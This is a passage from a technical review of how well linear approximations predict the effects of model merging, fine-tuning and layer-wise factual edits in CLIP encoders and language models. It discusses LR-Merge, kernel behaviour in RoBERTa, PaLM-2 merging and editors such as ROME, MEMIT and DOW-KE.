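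A full-batch pass is a single step, but in practice one pass often takes hundreds of smaller steps, and by the end of it the derivative has probably changed direction. Zhou and colleagues found that the gradients from the first five passes had cosine similarities above 0.8 with the first, and that merging models after one pass worked about as well as merging fully trained ones. These findings are compatible with the derivative changing this early, because a task vector can keep roughly the same direction in weight space while its effect on another task's outputs changes.

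### Complete merges and the midpoint rule

A complete merge is harder to predict than a small addition of one vector because it adds several task vectors and usually scales down A's own. For complete merges, a single derivative at the fine-tuned model gave drift cosines of 0.67 to 0.79. Two derivatives, taken a quarter and three quarters of the way from the fine-tuned model to the merge, gave 0.96 to 0.99.

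The improvement follows from how a change accumulates along a path. If Δ is the weight change from the fine-tuned model to the merge, the exact change in output is the average of the derivative along the way:

z_A(θ_A + Δ) − z_A(θ_A) = ∫₀¹ J_A(θ_A + sΔ)Δ ds

Taking the derivative only at the start treats it as constant, and the resulting error grows with the square of the length of Δ. The midpoint rule divides the path into K equal parts and averages the derivatives at their midpoints. If the derivative changes at a steady rate, its value at each midpoint is too high for one half of that part and too low for the other by the same amount, so the errors cancel. The remaining error depends on third derivatives and is of order ‖Δ‖³/K².

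In the four-unit network, the derivative rises steadily from 6 to 8 during the second application, so its midpoint value of 7 exactly equals the rise in the output. In CLIP, the derivative changes less steadily, so evaluating it at more points improves the prediction. For merges of six task vectors with α = 0.3, using four midpoints instead of one raised the drift cosine from 0.878 to 0.995 and reduced the average accuracy error from 3.97 points to 0.35.

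An editor needs to know the final weights to place the midpoints. The rule is therefore well suited to checking a proposed merge, but a closed-form edit starts without those weights. One solution is to calculate an edit, take the derivative halfway along it, and use that to correct the edit's length. The first edit to the four-unit network was meant to raise the output by 4, to 5, but raised it to 6. The derivative at its midpoint is 5, so the edit should be shortened to four fifths of its length, which gives an output of 4.84.

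### LR-Merge

Hidekel and Raviv used these findings to build LR-Merge, a method for improving an existing merge by adjusting how much of each task vector it contains. Let θ̄ be the weights of the current merge and a_t the amount of task vector t that LR-Merge has added so far. For new amounts α_t, the linear model predicts the logits

ẑ_A(α) = z_A(θ̄) + Σ_t (α_t − a_t)J_A(θ̄)τ_t

LR-Merge calculates one JVP for each pairing of a task's images with a task vector. It then chooses how much to adjust each task vector so that the predicted logits agree with the classes chosen by the separately fine-tuned models, with a penalty on large adjustments. This requires at most a few hundred images per task and no labels. After applying the adjustments, LR-Merge recalculates the derivatives at the new merge and solves once more. In the main experiments, it divided each task vector into 13 groups of weights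 and adjusted each group separately.

The predicted logits are linear in the amounts, so the cross-entropy objective with its penalty has a single minimum. An iterative solver finds it in a few seconds because the solver works on stored derivatives and never runs the merged network. When the researchers chose the amounts from scratch, minimising cross-entropy gave 80.7% accuracy, while minimising squared error gave 69.3% in closed form and 75.0% iteratively. All three methods used the same kind of linear model, so curvature error is unlikely to be the main reason for these differences. The comparison used only one set of fine-tuned models.

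The table shows average accuracy on the six tasks before and after the correction. RegMean merges each linear layer by least squares. Iso-C and Iso-CTS even out the strengths of different directions in the combined weight change. TIES keeps the largest entries of each task vector and resolves sign conflicts between the vectors.

| Original merge | Before | After LR-Merge |
|---|---|---|
| RegMean | 87.5% | 90.6% |
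| Iso-C | 88.8% | 91.3% |
| Iso-CTS | 88.2% | 91.5% |
| TIES | 77.1% | 86.1% |

LR-Merge had almost no effect on a RegMean merge of two tasks, but it raised the accuracy of a RegMean merge of 20 tasks from 71.1% to 77.3%. It did not improve AdaRank, a method whose merges were already close in accuracy to the separate models.

When the researchers took the derivatives at the pretrained model and changed nothing else, the correction lowered accuracy instead of raising it, from 87.5% for the original RegMean merge to 83.7%. Accuracy on house numbers alone fell by 24.5 points. RegMean is an extreme case because its least-squares solution moves some early layers very far from their pretrained values. But the pretrained derivatives also lowered accuracy by 6.4 points when the researchers chose the amounts without starting from a RegMean merge.

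The best point to take derivatives at is the one the editor is about to move from, which may not be the fine-tuned model either. Hidekel and Raviv generated 60 candidate merges close to an existing one and ranked them using derivatives taken at that merge. The rank correlation with actual accuracy was 0.95, and testing each candidate on a small set of images did about as well. The correlation was 0.50 to 0.67 when they took derivatives at the fine-tuned models and spread the candidates over a wider range.

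LR-Merge was no more accurate than optimising the real merged network. On the RegMean merges, full optimisation gained 3.24 points in 57 minutes, while LR-Merge gained 3.10 points in 16 minutes. When stopped after about the same time as LR-Merge, full optimisation gained 3.18 points. The linear model is mainly useful when an editor wants to try many settings or combinations of tasks, because it can reuse the same derivatives for all of them. Twenty such requests took about 17 minutes with LR-Merge and nearly 20 hours with full optimisation.

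### Does the error change with model size?

Hidekel and Raviv repeated the anchor comparison with two other CLIP encoders and three language models. They fine-tuned the language models with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them.

| Model | Drift cosine at fine-tuned model | Drift cosine at pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (88 million weights) | 0.949 | 0.122 |
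| ViT-B/16 (86 million) | 0.966 | 0.152 |
| ViT-L/14 (304 million) | 0.924 | 0.090 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.92 | 0.23–0.68 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.97–0.98 | 0.53–0.54 |

The CLIP results do not show that the approximation improves with size. The largest encoder had the lowest drift cosine at both anchors, although it lost the least accuracy under post-hoc linearisation. The differences are small, and the results for ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 each come from one set of fine-tuned models. The evidence that the pretrained anchor fails at both sizes is therefore stronger than the evidence that larger encoders are less linear.

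Among the language models, the drift cosine at the fine-tuned model rises with model size, but there is too little evidence to attribute the improvement to size. RoBERTa has a different architecture from the Pythia models and learned different tasks. The Pythia-1.4B figures cover only two ordered pairs, adding a French task vector to a mathematics model and the reverse, and its results at the pretrained anchor fall inside the range for Pythia-410M. LoRA might also keep a model closer to linear by restricting how its weights can change.

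The language experiments also measured outputs only when the model received the correct preceding text. In Pythia-410M, the predictions ranked changes in loss under this condition fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77, but their correlation with damage to freely generated text was 0.02.

*Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (Hidekel and Raviv, 2026), a related paper by the same researchers, provides some evidence from much smaller networks. Before any training on task B, they used the closed-form formula for side effects, with the model trained on task A as the anchor, to predict how learning B would change the outputs on A. The drift cosine was above 0.99 for both a small fully connected network on digits and a convolutional network with about 200,000 weights on CIFAR-10.

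Those scores are higher than CLIP's, which counts against the idea that small networks are always harder to predict. But the paper is unclear about whether the hidden layers were trained in these tests. If only the output layer was trained, the prediction would be exact for a network of any size, except for error from incomplete training. According to the paper, the formula should become less accurate when all the layers of a deep network are fine-tuned.

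### Consequences for editing

These results suggest that an editor should recalculate the Jacobian at the current weights before each substantial edit. This may be less necessary for networks trained to stay nearly linear, such as those produced by τJp, TAK or DELTA, because the pretrained derivatives might stay accurate for longer. Hidekel and Raviv did not test models produced by these methods.

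An edit can also remain useful after the derivatives used to calculate it are out of date. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) calculates weight changes that stop language models from producing unwanted content. When further fine-tuning weakened the effect, adding the same weight change again often restored it. But suppressing some content is a looser requirement than predicting every output, so this doesn't mean the old linear model was still accurate.

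Shorter steps reduce the error if the editor recalculates the derivatives between them. *ATM* (Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from ordinary task arithmetic. It alternates between fine-tuning a ViT-B/16 separately on each task and merging the results, so each new task vector starts from the latest merge. With ten passes through each task's data in total, merging after every pass gave 88% accuracy, about 16 points more than merging once at the end. Every round needs data for all the tasks, so this approach is closer to joint training than to a one-off edit.

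In *Not Every Change Is Necessary*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026) remove knowledge from language models through a series of small closed-form edits, limiting how much forgetting each edit is meant to produce. After editing an attention layer, they recalculate the derivatives before editing the layer that processes its output. If an edit's actual effect on the network differs too much from the predicted effect, they reject the edit and try a smaller one.

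Of the methods compared on the Harry Potter books, this one had the lowest overlap with the original text and the highest score on a test of general knowledge (43.3%, compared with 46.4% before unlearning). These results don't isolate the benefit of recalculating the derivatives, because the method ends with ordinary optimisation that repairs other abilities.

McKinney and colleagues note that the error from linearising a neural network is typically unknown, so anyone editing a network has to measure it. The measurement should follow the direction of the edit, because a test in random directions can miss the problem, as the random anchors did. A simple estimate is to take the derivative along the edit at its end, subtract the derivative at its start, and halve the result. For the first edit to the four-unit network, the derivatives are 6 and 4, so the estimate is 1, which is exactly the curvature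 error.

Hidekel and Raviv used a curvature estimate that also needs only one extra JVP. It ranked their predictions almost perfectly by how badly they failed, with a correlation of 0.991, but it cannot guarantee that a particular prediction is accurate. For a single finished edit, running the edited network, as HypoLoop does, takes less compute than calculating another derivative.

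## Language models: fine-tuning, merging across sizes and layer-wise factual edits

Language models cover a much wider range of sizes than the CLIP encoders, so testing them might show more clearly whether larger networks suit linear edits better. Researchers have tested whether fine-tuning follows a fixed kernel in models with 125 million to 8 billion weights, and they have merged fine-tuned models with up to 64 billion weights. Other methods edit individual facts by solving a linear system for one layer at a time, without using the NTK.

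### Does fine-tuning follow a fixed kernel?

Malladi and colleagues ran the main early test in 2022. They used RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights that predicts missing words, on 14 classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they drew 16 or 64 training examples per class and compared ordinary fine-tuning with a classifier fitted using the empirical kernel at the pretrained weights. On 12 of the 14 tasks, the kernel classifier consistently reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's score.

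If a kernel classifier performs well, the pretrained gradients contain enough information for the task, but fine-tuning may still have left the linear regime. Malladi and colleagues therefore also applied post-hoc linearisation and measured how much the kernel changed. They counted a task as showing kernel behaviour if the linearised model kept at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning and the kernel's entries changed, on average, by less than twice their original size. Eight tasks met both criteria. The table shows accuracy on six tasks with 64 examples per class.

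| Task | Pretrained | Linearised | Fine-tuned | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews, two classes | 86.2% | 94.0% | 93.7% | 104% |
| Film reviews, two classes | 79.0% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 93% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 32.6% | 42.9% | 48.5% | 65% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 51.2% | 60.4% | 74.2% | 40% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 48.1% | 55.1% | 67.9% | 35% |
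| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 49.8% | 56.9% | 76.9% | 26% |

Both thresholds are loose, since a kernel entry could nearly triple and still pass. Malladi and colleagues set them by hand and advise readers to look at the underlying figures. In those figures, the model is almost linear on two-class reviews and clearly non-linear on sentence pairs. The network is the same in every row, so the difference must come from the tasks and the training.

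Much of the kernel classifier's ability to match fine-tuning seems to come from the prompt. Standard fine-tuning adds a new output layer that turns the model's activations into class scores. Prompt-based fine-tuning adds a phrase such as "It was ___." to a review and compares the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" in the blank. On two-class film reviews with 16 examples per class, the kernel classifier was 0.7 points less accurate than fine-tuning when both used the prompt, and 17.4 points less accurate when neither did.

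A suitable prompt makes the task resemble pretraining, so fine-tuning has to change the outputs less. That lowers κ in a network of any size. The tasks where the kernel failed tended to have awkward prompts. For sorting questions by type, the prompt was only a blank and a colon, and the kernel classifier scored 56.0% against 80.3% for fine-tuning. This explanation came after the results, but a separate test supports it. When Malladi and colleagues cut the prompt for reviews down to a bare blank, the kernel also did poorly.

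The kernel also depends on the optimiser. Language models usually train with Adam, which early in training moves every weight by about the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. Malladi and colleagues show that the kernel for this update is J(x) sign(J(x′))ᵀ instead of J(x)J(x′)ᵀ. A closed-form edit built from Jᵀ therefore may not predict the weights that Adam would reach, even if the network is exactly linear.

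They could not isolate the effect of size. Public models that are wider are usually deeper as well, as RoBERTa-large is compared with RoBERTa-base.

### Keeping fine-tuning close to the start

An editor can also try to enforce the linear regime by penalising distance from the pretrained weights. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* tests this during LoRA fine-tuning, again with RoBERTa-base. Each cell below gives how far the weights moved, the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearised models, and the fine-tuned model's accuracy. CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatical, and SST-2 is the two-class film review task.

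| Penalty | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 / 1.47 / 79.7% | 2.52 / 2.79 / 91.6% |
| 1 | 0.61 / 1.27 / 80.2% | 0.52 / 3.22 / 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.35 / 1.12 / 79.6% | 0.34 / 2.30 / 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.28 / 1.06 / 74.6% | 0.29 / 1.71 / 89.3% |

A moderate penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, but it also improved linearity less than one might expect. On SST-2, a penalty of 10 cut the distance by 87% but the gap by only 17%. With a penalty of 1, the distance fell by 79% and the gap grew. If curvature error alone caused the gap, it should have fallen roughly with the square of the distance. Part of the gap may have another source, because in the paper's theory the linearised model has its own trained weights, which can differ from those of the fine-tuned model.

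The theoretical bound has a similar weakness, since it grows with training time and stays above zero even for an exactly linear network. It supports the general idea that a penalty can replace width, but someone editing a model could not use it to certify a particular edit. The proof also assumes squared error and plain gradient descent, while the experiments used cross-entropy and a variant of Adam.

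### A stable kernel in models with 8 billion weights

The kernel has also proved useful in much larger models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, used it to choose extra training examples for subjects with little data, such as medicine and law. When they fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on financial text with LoRA, the kernels changed in size, but each kernel's cosine similarity to its starting version stayed above 0.99.

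Closed-form editing needs a kernel that stays closer to constant than this. Wang and colleagues prove that training follows the starting kernel to within a bounded error, but at a cosine of exactly 0.99 the bound is still about 14% of the kernel's size at each step.

Near-duplicate inputs make the problem worse. Suppose inputs A and B have a kernel overlap of 0.99, and training changes it to 0.98. The cosine between the old and new kernel tables is still above 0.9999. Yet if an editor applied the old coefficients to the new gradients to raise A's output by 1 and leave B's unchanged, the edit would raise A's by 1.5 and lower B's by 0.5.

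A stable kernel does not guarantee a stable Jacobian. If training rotated every input's gradient in the same way, their inner products, which make up the kernel, would not change, but a weight change calculated from the old gradients would no longer have its intended effect. The stable kernels are therefore compatible with Hidekel and Raviv's finding that CLIP's derivatives change direction early.

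Choosing data only requires the kernel to rank examples, and it did this well enough to be useful. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from the target subject raised Llama's average score by 0.8 points. Adding 9,000 general examples chosen with the kernel raised the gain to 8.7 points. Randomly chosen examples also helped, so only part of the improvement came from using the kernel to choose them.

Both of these models have about 8 billion weights and differ from RoBERTa in almost every respect besides size, so the results cannot establish a trend with size. Hidekel and Raviv's small LoRA tests on Pythia could not establish one either.

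### Merging models with 1 to 64 billion weights

The evidence on merging covers a much wider range of model sizes. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) used PaLM-2, a family of Google language models from 2023, at sizes of 1, 8, 24 and 64 billion weights. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of eight kinds of task, including summarisation, sentiment analysis and several forms of question answering, and updated all the weights. They started from either the ordinary pretrained model or an instruction-tuned one, which had been further trained on a broad collection of tasks written as instructions. They then merged two, four, six or eight of the fine-tuned models, using four methods.

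The table shows how well models merged by task arithmetic performed when the starting model was instruction-tuned. A score of 1 means the merged model did as well on each task as the model fine-tuned for it.

| Models merged | 1B | 8B | 24B | 64B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

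Larger models generally merged better, with some exceptions. When Yadav and colleagues averaged the weights of eight models, the merged 24B model scored 0.77, lower than the merged 1B model at 0.83. Scores for merges of fewer models are averages over three random selections of tasks, but a merge of all eight has only one possible selection.

The starting model affected the score more than size did. With PaLM-2 models that had not been instruction-tuned, merging eight models instead of two lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.39. Yadav and colleagues give these figures for the 8B model, but the instruction-tuned figures they quote beside them match the 1B column of their full results. At either size, instruction tuning raised the score for a merge of eight by more than 0.40, while going from 1 to 64 billion weights raised it by 0.07. Pretraining had also mattered more than size in CLIP.

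### Why easier merging is only indirect evidence

Good merging doesn't require linear outputs. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* explains it mainly through the shape of the loss. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights tend to stay in one broad region of low loss, so their average is in that region too. For a given task with loss ℒ, it gives the bound

ℒ(θ_avg) − ½(ℒ(θ₁) + ℒ(θ₂)) ≤ (M/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

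where θ_avg is the average of two sets of weights and M limits the curvature of the loss. The merge is safe if the models are close together or the loss is flat. The loss can be flat even where the outputs are strongly curved, because its second derivative multiplies the outputs' curvature by the slope of the loss, and that slope is near zero wherever the model already fits well.

Width may also help merging for reasons unrelated to the kernel. The survey cites a proof that, with high probability, a straight path of low loss can join wide enough two-layer networks from separate training runs. The proof covers only the loss along this path, not whether the outputs change linearly.

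Linearity doesn't guarantee good merging, since CLIP's task vectors still interfered after linearised fine-tuning. A larger language model might merge better because its tasks overlap less. It also tends to start out better at each task, so fine-tuning has less to change.

Yadav and colleagues suggest several causes, including better weight disentanglement, a flatter loss and an excess of weights relative to the training data, but did not test any of these. They also found that the four merging methods gave similar results in the 64B instruction-tuned model. Two of the methods, TIES and Dare-TIES, are designed largely to remove interference, so their lack of advantage fits with there being little interference to remove.

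Sommariva and colleagues ran an averaging check on their DELTA students. Repeating it at each of the four sizes would directly test whether the larger models are closer to linear, and would take little compute compared with the experiments themselves.

### Editing a fact with one layer's weights

The best-known methods for factual editing, ROME (2022) and MEMIT (2023), treat part of a language model as a lookup table, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *DOW-KE*. Each layer adds to a running vector for every token (a word or part of a word). Part of what it adds comes from a feed-forward block, whose final step multiplies a vector of activations k by a weight matrix W. The methods treat k as a key that identifies a subject, such as the United Kingdom, and v = Wk as a value that carries facts about it, such as the prime minister's name.

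To change the fact, the editor begins by freezing all the weights and using gradient descent to find an activation, at the last token of the subject, that makes the model give the new answer. This yields a target for the layer. A linear solve then finds the change to W that produces it:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ holds the keys of the facts to edit, one per column, and R holds the differences between their target and current values. C is the average of kkᵀ over a large sample of ordinary text, so the λC term penalises changes to the values of other keys. This formula is the closed-form edit with one equation per weight, applied to each row of W, with C replacing the identity matrix.

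The value is exactly linear in W, so the curvature error at that layer is zero, as in the last-layer edits of shape networks. But the layers above respond nonlinearly to the edited value.

The formula is also not an NTK calculation for the whole model. At a single token, the gradient of an output with respect to W is gkᵀ, where g is the derivative of that output with respect to v. The NTK for this matrix is therefore (k·k′)(g·g′). ROME and MEMIT use the keys, weighted by C, but leave out g, which describes how later layers respond. The theory of infinitely wide networks does not support these methods or predict when they should fail.

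### How much of the target a layer delivers

Even at the layer itself, the penalty stops an edit from fully reaching its target. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, derive the shortfall for a single fact. The layer delivers a fraction E/(1 + E) of the requested change, where

E = kᵀC⁻¹k/λ

The fact's editability, E, is high when the key points in a direction that ordinary text rarely uses. With E = 2, the edit produces two thirds of the intended change.

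MEMIT can edit many facts at once, so it spreads the changes over several layers, from the lowest to the highest. At each layer, it measures the remaining gap at the top edited layer, divides it by the number of layers left to edit, and solves for a weight update that produces that share. The gap would close exactly if every update produced its full share and the layers in between passed it on unchanged.

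Chen and colleagues measured how far edits fell short of their target in Llama-3-8B with AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT that confines changes to directions ordinary text hardly uses. After edits to all five chosen layers, about 33% of the target change was still missing. Each layer delivered roughly half of its share, and the changes also shifted direction on the way to the top layer. The cosine between the change a layer added and the change that arrived at the top was multiplied by about 0.73 for every layer it passed through.

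These two losses are enough to account for the gap. If each of five layers delivers half its share and nothing is lost in between, the remaining fraction is

0.9 × 0.875 × 0.833 × 0.75 × 0.5 ≈ 0.25

If each contribution also shrinks by a factor of 0.73 per layer on its way up, the result is about 0.34, which is very close to the measured value. The estimate is rough because it treats the change in direction as a simple loss of strength.

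Little of this is evidence against linearisation. The penalty causes the shortfall at each layer, as the formula predicts. Some of what is lost as the edit passes through the later layers may be curvature error, but much of it could be the first-order response of those layers, which a layer-by-layer solve ignores but a solve with the Jacobian of the whole network would include.

Missing a third of the target is also less serious than it sounds, because these methods deliberately set the target higher than necessary. When Chen and colleagues multiplied all the weight changes by a common factor, a factor of 0.9 gave the best overall score. Larger factors made more edits succeed but damaged more unrelated facts.

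Their own method, DOW-KE, optimises the final answer directly. It writes each layer's change as a product AB. B still comes from a formula, which uses the keys and the text statistics. It determines which inputs the edit responds to, and so limits side effects. Gradient descent through the whole model then chooses A for all the layers together.

### The same editors on three models

Chen and colleagues compared several editors on GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights), GPT-J (6 billion) and Llama 3 (8 billion), after 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The scores combine how often the edit worked, how often it carried over to rephrased questions, and how well the model retained unrelated facts. Each cell gives two scores, the first on the CounterFact collection of facts and the second on zsRE. BLUE is a variant that sets separate targets for the lowest and highest edited layers.

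| Editor | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 52.8 / 26.3 | 54.5 / 21.8 | 57.7 / 1.2 |
| MEMIT | 77.4 / 46.5 | 82.6 / 55.0 | 59.9 / 26.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 83.9 / 49.3 | 89.2 / 53.8 | 84.6 / 57.4 |
| BLUE | 89.5 / 50.0 | 89.3 / 54.2 | 89.3 / 57.0 |
| DOW-KE | 87.7 / 54.4 | 90.9 / 61.1 | 90.8 / 60.3 |

Most editors did somewhat better on GPT-J than on the smaller GPT2-XL, but MEMIT did far worse on Llama 3, the largest of the three. On CounterFact, BLUE did equally well with all three models. The choice of editor mattered much more than the choice of model. The models differ in family and training data as well as size, and most of the figures for the older editors come from earlier papers.

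Some of the variation between models may come from the penalty. Liu and colleagues tested a fixed λ of 15,000 on 10,000 facts. It was too strong for Llama, where many edits failed, and too weak for GPT-J, where the edits did more damage to unrelated facts. Their method, GEDIT, sets λ separately for each fact so that the layer always produces the same share of the change. A comparison between models at a fixed λ can therefore reflect the size of their keys, which is unrelated to how linear the models are.

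### Thousands of edits in a row

Editors often have to make changes one after another. Liu and colleagues made 10,000 successive edits to each of the same three models, and gave all the layer-wise editors a mechanism for protecting earlier edits. They counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's most probable output, whereas earlier work had often required only that it be more probable than the old answer.

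When AlphaEdit applied CounterFact edits to Llama 3 one at a time, new edits failed, earlier ones disappeared, and accuracy on unrelated facts fell to zero. In GPT-J, 83.7% of edits still succeeded, but accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 14.3% to 3.6%. Llama 3 was the largest model and was damaged the most, the opposite of what one would expect if size made linear edits safer.

Liu and colleagues prevented the collapse by changing AlphaEdit's penalty so that no edit could affect the directions ordinary text uses most. The same Llama model then withstood all 10,000 edits, with a success rate of 77.8%, so its size did not make the collapse inevitable. Larger batches also helped. Editing 200 facts at a time requires only 50 updates, and each solve can account for all 200 together.

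How much of this damage comes from non-linearity depends on whether the edits are in one layer or several. If an editor changes a single layer, the keys that reach it stay the same, because they depend only on the layers below. Successive changes to W then add exactly, so forgetting at that layer comes entirely from interference between edits, and the editor can calculate how far each new edit shifts an old fact's value. If the editor changes several layers, edits to the lower ones alter the keys that reach the higher ones, so protection based on the old keys gradually becomes less accurate.

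*ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder problem, in which each edit inserts a long passage instead of a single fact. Models edited with existing methods lost their general abilities within 100 to 200 such edits. After 500 edits with ManiEdit, the model stayed within 1 to 2% of the original on most of the general tests. ManiEdit weights its penalty by C, as MEMIT does, and also steers each update away from the keys of earlier edits. This protection is approximate, because the weighting by C can turn the final update partly back towards those keys.

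ManiEdit also chooses which tokens in a passage to edit, favoring keys with a high kᵀC⁻¹k, the same quantity that determines editability. For a fixed change in value, the smallest possible disturbance to ordinary text is the squared length of the change divided by kᵀC⁻¹k, so these keys can be edited with less disturbance. Highly editable facts caused more damage in GEDIT's experiments, but those experiments held λ fixed, so these facts also received more of the requested change.
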